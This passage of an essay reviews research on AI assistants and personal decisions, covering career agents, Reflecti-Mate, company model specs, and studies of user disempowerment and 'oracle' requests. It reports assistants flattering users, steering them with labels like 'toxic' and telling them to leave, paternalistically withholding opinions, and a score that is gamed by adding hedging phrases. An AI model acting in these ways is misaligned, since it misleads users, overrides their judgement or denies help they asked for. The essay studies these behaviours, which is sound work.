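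The link between repeated demands and doubt was weaker (0.12) and could be due to chance. If pressure causes doubt, this link should be the strongest, since pressure is greatest when people are asked again. The result doesn't fit the other explanation well either, because hesitant people were the ones who were asked again. There may have been too few repeated demands, fewer than two per person, to show a clear link with anything.

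Other checks also gave mixed results. The coefficient fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the third day, which had the most demands. Among the students it was 0.10, which could easily be chance. The researchers had also predicted that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but neither prediction held. The demands also can't explain why the agent's users were less committed than those who used the form, because people who faced more demands made, if anything, slightly more commitments.

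An experiment could test whether pressure causes doubt by randomly assigning people to an agent that accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer or to one that asks again. Nepal and colleagues already recommend asking for each decision only once and not praising an option while asking someone to choose. The agent in their study praised an option in nearly half of its demands. Their advice is worth following even if pressure doesn't cause doubt, because a person who says "both" or "I don't know yet" has chosen not to decide for now, and an agent that keeps asking doesn't respect that choice. Rogers let his clients set the pace for similar reasons.

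### Is more doubt a bad result?

The programme was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one, so more doubt counts as a failure by that standard. But doubt can also arise when someone thinks properly about a decision for the first time.

Suppose the person with the job offer starts the week sure they should take it and finishes unsure. They are better informed if they had never before considered how much they rely on their friends, but worse off if they had good reasons for going and just got tired of defending them. A questionnaire about doubt would give the same score in both cases.

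Some of the results fit the hopeful reading. The agent's users became more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of them. This broader exploration was the largest difference in the table above. The users were about 25 on average, an age when many people have good reason to explore careers before they settle on one. Their writing also contained more language associated with insight than that of people who used the form.

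Other results suggest that the doubt did not come from more careful thought. The agent's users explored their plans in less depth, and the agent hardly ever raised an objection that could have given them a new reason to doubt. About two thirds of participants said the programme hadn't changed the way they thought about themselves. The agent's users also ended with a weaker sense of purpose, which is hard to count as a benefit unless it is a temporary effect of reconsidering.

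Little of this was visible in the conversations, where people sounded slightly more certain at the end of a session than at the beginning (4.3 versus 4.1). A developer who judged the agent by how its conversations ended would have thought it was helping people decide.

The agent seems to have left people less settled without making them think harder, but the effects are too small and mixed to be sure. One participant's comment, "For this study I had to choose one direction," suggests that the script was part of the problem. Asking people a year or two later what they had chosen, and whether they would choose it again, would be a much better test than measuring their doubt a few days after the programme began.

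### Choosing the next question

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent that helps people think about a big decision without asking them to make it. Users first write down everything they can think of. The agent sorts their thoughts into three main kinds: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (what happened before, to them or to people they know). It then calculates two numbers for each kind:

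attention = sum over all thoughts of (1 + number of supporting details)

average depth = attention ÷ number of thoughts.

The person with the job offer might produce the following profile.

| Kind of thought | What they wrote | Attention | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The pay is better, which would clear a debt; rents are higher; the firm wants an answer by Friday | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 |
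| Internal | They would miss their friends | 1 | 1 |
| Experiential | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

At each turn the agent chooses, partly at random, whether to broaden the person's thinking or deepen it. To broaden it, the agent picks the kind of thought that has received the least attention and takes a question from a prepared list, such as what experience the person has of moving to a new place. To deepen it, the agent writes a follow-up question about a thought with little detail, such as missing their friends. If the person gives only a short answer about a thought, the agent becomes less likely to return to it, whereas Soh and colleagues' agent did roughly the opposite when people hesitated.

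Tarvirdians and colleagues tested this agent with 128 adults who were facing decisions such as changing jobs, having a child or moving to another city. Each person wrote alone, then had at least ten exchanges with either it or a simpler agent. The simpler agent used the same language model and had instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking, but it kept no profile.

| | Reflecti-Mate | Simpler agent |
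|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the questions helped them combine "head, heart, and gut" | 72% | 44% |
| Agreed that the questions helped them elaborate | 72% | 79% (no clear difference) |

People who used Reflecti-Mate also used fewer words associated with reasoning (by 0.51 SD) and more words associated with emotion (0.35 SD) and intuition (0.24 SD). With the simpler agent, reasoning words dominated, even among people who started by writing mostly about their feelings.

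Tarvirdians and colleagues attribute these differences to the profile, but the prepared questions may explain most of them. One asks "what does your heart want?" and another asks what emotions come up, and such questions would probably draw out more emotional words with or without the profile. The simpler agent had to make up all its questions. A fairer comparison would have it pick questions at random from the same list. The study also measured only people's language and opinions, so it can't show whether they made better decisions. Nor can it show whether a given decision needs a balance of reasoning and emotion, since someone choosing between two mortgages, for example, may be right to think mostly about the numbers.

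Ten participants across both agents complained that the agent could only ask questions or said they had expected advice too. When people asked for an opinion, the agent replied that it couldn't give one. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, but they worry that advice given too early could weaken people's control over important decisions. The ten participants had no such switch, so they couldn't choose which kind of help to get.

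## When users ask an assistant to decide for them

The people who wanted advice from Tarvirdians and colleagues' agents had at least joined a study about thinking through a decision, whereas someone who types "Should I leave my partner?" into a general chatbot has only asked a question. Chatbot companies have to decide in advance how their models should reply, and they have published some of their rules.

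### What the companies want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) uses almost the same example. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and go through the pros and cons with the user instead of giving a verdict. OpenAI promised to introduce this behaviour soon for high-stakes personal decisions. It also admitted that an update earlier that year, since withdrawn, had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

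This policy forbids the assistant from giving a verdict but still lets it tell users a lot. It can point out that a user has had the same complaint for three years, and a lopsided list of pros and cons may amount to a recommendation. The announcement makes no exception for users who have answered the assistant's questions and still want an opinion.

OpenAI has since taken a subtler position in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version on 29 October 2026 that rests on five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

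*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a passage that warns models against seeking the user's immediate approval and against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what the user "really" wants. A model that makes the second mistake "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". For example, before a user sends an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what they would decide after more thought as a decision they have already made.

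That warning also applies to a chatbot that withholds an opinion on the guess that the user would, on reflection, prefer to decide alone. Newsroom America calls the new guidance on agency "defaults", and Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, so a user who insists on an opinion can probably get one. He complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

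Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why, uses a different test. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Claude may accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. The test works well for code but is harder to apply to a question about a relationship, because Claude can't know what the user would think after a week's reflection.

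### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone asking about their partner could be disempowered in all three ways. Claude might hear only one side and wrongly agree that the partner is lying, persuade the user that loyalty matters less than they thought, and write a break-up message that the user sends but doesn't mean.

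Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. People who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. The study therefore did not measure independent performance, which Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model ratings were within one level. That standard is lenient, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on those that people rated severe.

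| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | below 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

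Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have so many users that even a low rate means many cases. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The figures in the last two rows are probably underestimates, because they count only users who revealed the problem in the same conversation. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, regretted it immediately, and told Claude that the words weren't really theirs.

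The 8% figure for relationships measures the potential for disempowerment, not how many users Claude harmed. A conversation can count as having moderate potential because the user keeps asking "what should I do" about important matters, even if the advice is excellent. The researchers accept that a doctor has the same kind of potential to disempower a patient. Whether that happens depends on how the doctor acts.

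#### Users liked these conversations

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they had expressed regret. It was above average where they had adopted false beliefs, which suggests they hadn't noticed.

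Users who gave these ratings may have found the advice useful, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same question. The ratings therefore don't show that people prefer to lose control of their lives. But a company that trained a model only on such ratings could easily make it more willing to decide for people.

The researchers tested whether Anthropic's training encourages disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Such training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to solve it.

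#### Did Claude turn users back to their own values?

The study's main results don't include how often Claude did this. Its summaries of severe cases describe Claude calling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave, without meaningfully helping them clarify what they wanted from a relationship. Users rarely pushed back. These are the worst conversations, so they don't show how Claude usually answers the question.

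Measuring this would be difficult. The program that classified replies in the reward-model test sometimes rated the same advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer could improve an assistant's score by adding such a phrase to every recommendation.

HumanAgencyBench comes closer to measuring how assistants usually behave, because it gives every model the same set of simulated requests. In 2025, it reported low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on one of the six tests, which checks whether a model tries to change users' values. More capable models were not consistently better. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use today.

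### Asking for a verdict

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies users' requests rather than the assistant's behaviour. It says a person uses a language model as an "oracle" when they ask it to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording in a personal matter. The table applies the paper's categories to the partner question.

| Task | Using the model as an oracle | Using it as an aid |
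|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Is he losing interest in me?" | "What might explain why he's so quiet?" |
| Judging | "Am I wrong to be angry?" | "How might other people see this?" |
| Choosing | "Should I leave him?" | "What are my options?" |
| Writing | "Write him a break-up message." | "Here's my message. Make it kinder." |

In two public collections of conversations, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of prompts about understanding or judging something. They did so in only about 45% of prompts about choosing what to do, and in the rest they asked for options or likely consequences.

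Cheng and colleagues also used a program to analyse the chat histories of 52 consenting American users of ChatGPT or Claude, which contained about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of prompts that asked for a verdict rose steadily over that time (a correlation of 0.80 with the date), though the correlation does not show how large the rise was. The models also changed a great deal in those years, so users may have asked for verdicts more often partly because the answers had improved.

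Most participants misjudged how they used the assistant. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common kind of request. They ranked asking for decisions fourth overall, but it was first. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

After seeing the analysis, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. They also said how they would like an AI system to answer personal questions:

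- 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and help with reaching their own conclusion.
- 22 leaned towards help with reaching their own conclusion.
- 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

Both sides of the argument can use these answers. Only six people mainly wanted instructions, but 30 of the 52 wanted at least as much direction as help with thinking, so an assistant that never gave an opinion would disappoint most of them. The group was small, and unusual in that everyone had volunteered to have their chats analysed. They had just learned how often they asked the assistant "what to think or do", which may have embarrassed some into preferring the more independent option.

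People's preferences also depend on what researchers ask them. In another test, 200 people compared direct answers with replies from models trained to avoid verdicts. They preferred the direct answers overall, but chose the other replies when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

### The paternalism objection

An adult who asks "Should I leave my partner?" has already decided to get an opinion. People make important choices by consulting friends, praying, writing lists or following their instincts, and they are free to choose how. If the assistant replies only with questions because it believes thinking the problem through would be better for the user, it replaces the user's judgement about what help they need with its own. This is paternalistic, even if the assistant does it gently and in the name of autonomy.

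The assistant is also badly placed to make that judgement. The user may have spent a year thinking about the relationship, talked it over with everyone they trust, and answered "What matters most to you?" many times. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants said they tend to let AI decide when stressed, then work things out themselves again when life returns to normal. That could be a sensible way to use limited energy.

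A user who asks for a recommendation still makes the decision. They can reject the advice, and may learn something by doing so. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they had already preferred. Similarly, a user who reads "I think you should leave" and feels dismayed has learned something about what they want, perhaps faster than they would have by answering ten questions.

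An assistant that withholds its opinion may still sway the user toward it. The research on steering by questions suggests that an assistant's questions can reflect its view, and that the user is less likely to notice this than an open recommendation.

The objection has limits, because a right to choose one's own adviser is not a right to an opinion from every adviser. A friend who says "I'd rather not tell you what to do" hasn't wronged anyone. An assistant may also decline for reasons unrelated to the user's own good, such as having heard only one side of a quarrel and never met the partner. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude most often risked misleading users about what other people think or feel, mainly by agreeing too readily or by being too precise about things it couldn't know. Saying "I can't tell from this whether he still loves you" is honest and not paternalistic, whereas "You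 need to work that out for yourself" may be paternalistic.

Coin flips are also an imperfect comparison, since nobody thinks the coin knows anything. A chatbot gives reasons, refers to details of the user's life and sounds confident. Someone dismayed by its advice may conclude that their feelings are wrong. *Who's in Charge?* mentions a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off in the long run. This suggests that an answer may be less valuable than the person asking for it expects, though the trial doesn't show that questions would have helped more.

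### Three replies

#### Users may have longer-term aims

People can want an answer now and also want to become less dependent on answers. The 23 participants who used AI more than they would like seem to want both. When they ask for a verdict, a question might serve their wish to be less dependent, which they didn't mention in the request.

But the assistant usually doesn't know whether a user is one of them. Slightly more people in the same study thought they used AI about the right amount, and a survey doesn't show what a particular user wants. The reply works much better when users have stated the aim themselves, for example by writing last month that they wanted to stop asking a chatbot about every argument. The assistant could then remind them of this and ask whether they still want to stop. Refusing to answer because of what they said last month would ignore the possibility that they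 had changed their mind.

Assistants help create the demand for answers. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, contradicted them, or did neither. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one, and 4.4% to the one that did neither. If an assistant's behaviour makes people ask for verdicts more often, a developer can't treat those requests as a fixed fact about what users want. Still, the difference was about one message in a hundred, which is a reason to avoid building flattering chatbots but only a weak reason to deny someone an answer.

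#### Users can choose in advance

A setting like the study modes could let users choose to get questions before opinions on personal matters. An assistant that withheld its opinion at first would then be following the user's instructions. The user could exempt some subjects or limit how many questions the assistant asks before giving its view.

This answers the objection for everyone who uses the setting. But people who don't know how often they ask for verdicts have little reason to look for the setting, and most people in Cheng and colleagues' study didn't know. Showing users their habits might help. When asked what they would change after seeing their reports, 19 of the 52 said they wanted to rely less on AI for verdicts, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. Some people will see their reports and choose to carry on as before.

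#### The assistant can ask once and then answer

If there is no setting for this, the assistant could say, "I can tell you which way I'd lean, or help you work it out. Which would you prefer?" Answering takes the user a few seconds, and a user who wants an opinion gets it in the next message.

Asking users what kind of help they want is more reliable than guessing. Cheng and colleagues had seven language models infer from a prompt whether the user wanted a fast answer, wanted to learn, or wanted to figure things out alone. Three commercial models chose "fast answer" for about half the prompts (49% to 58%), while four small open models chose it for at most 8%. Since all seven were given the same prompts, at least some must often have been wrong about what users wanted.

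The assistant has to accept the user's reply, though. If the user asks for an opinion and the assistant asks how they feel instead, the choice it offered wasn't real. The career trial suggests that repeating a question may be unwise even when people are undecided.

Regular users would also get tired of the question. Someone who asks about their partner every evening would soon answer it without reading, much as people accept cookies on websites. The assistant could remember their preference, but then someone who chose verdicts on a bad day might keep getting them for years. *Who's in Charge?* proposes that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do in human relationships. An occasional "You've asked me about him most nights this month. Is this helping?" would interrupt people less than a question every evening, and it would tell them how often they ask, which they probably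 don't know.

### Telling the facts and asking about the values

"Should I leave my partner?" contains several questions, and the assistant is better placed to answer some of them than others.

| Part of the question | Who can answer it | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| How would we end our joint lease? | The assistant, if it has the lease or knows the local rules | Tell |
| Is it normal for him to control all my money? | The assistant, for the most part | Tell, and explain why it can be a warning sign |
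| Has he changed after earlier promises? | The user | Ask |
| Does he still love me? | The partner, if anyone | Admit that it can't know |
| Do I want children more than I want to stay with him? | The user | Ask, or make its advice depend on the answer |

Turning the first two into questions would not help the user's autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* counts inaccurate beliefs as disempowering in themselves, so a user who stays because they wrongly think they can't get out of the lease is worse off if the assistant only asked how they felt about moving. Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish facts from advice. When someone asks whether to do a PhD, the researchers classify advice to apply as an oracle's reply, even if facts support it, but they don't classify facts about PhD programmes that way.

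Facts and values are not always easy to separate. "He's a narcissist" sounds like a diagnosis, but people often mean it as a moral judgement. An assistant that lists only true facts can also steer the user by choosing which ones to mention. If it explains how to end the lease but not how to find a couples counsellor, the user will probably notice that it favours separation.

An assistant can give an opinion and still let the user decide what matters most by making the opinion conditional. If a user asks whether to leave their partner, the assistant might say that it would lean towards leaving, because the partner has kept reading the user's messages after being asked three times to stop. It could add that it has heard only one side, and that it would suggest counselling first if keeping the family together matters most to the user. The user gets an answer, can see which fact and which value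 it depends on, and can correct either.

### When there is no time for questions

Some people who ask whether to leave their partner are in danger. About one in 300 of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* showed signs of severe vulnerability, and summaries of these conversations mention domestic violence, strangulation and suicidal thoughts. The researchers conclude that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis, because trying to empower someone could do harm if it delays the help they need.

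Suppose a user writes, "He choked me last night. Should I leave?" The assistant should say plainly that this is dangerous and that strangulation can cause injuries that appear later and need medical attention. It should also explain how to reach the emergency services and a domestic-violence helpline. Replying instead with an exploration of what the user values in the relationship would be a serious failure. The assistant may still need to ask, "Are you safe right now?", because the answer affects what the user should do first, but it can ask this without withholding the other information.

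Even when a user asks whether to leave a violent partner, the assistant shouldn't simply tell them to leave tonight. Leaving can provoke more violence, and the assistant doesn't know whether the user has somewhere to go or whether the partner reads their messages. Telling the user how to safely contact a trained adviser, who can help them plan, is more useful than deciding for them. Someone with chest pain who asks whether to wait until morning likewise needs to be told to call an ambulance, because making them work it out doesn't support their autonomy.

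Danger also makes people easier to influence. *Who's in Charge?* found that the potential for disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability, as did the share of those cases in which users showed signs of actual disempowerment. About a quarter of the people who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no functioning support from anyone else. They have the most to lose if an assistant refuses to help or starts making their decisions for them. An assistant can be direct with them about injuries, helplines and the risk of further violence without telling them whether they still love their partner or should.
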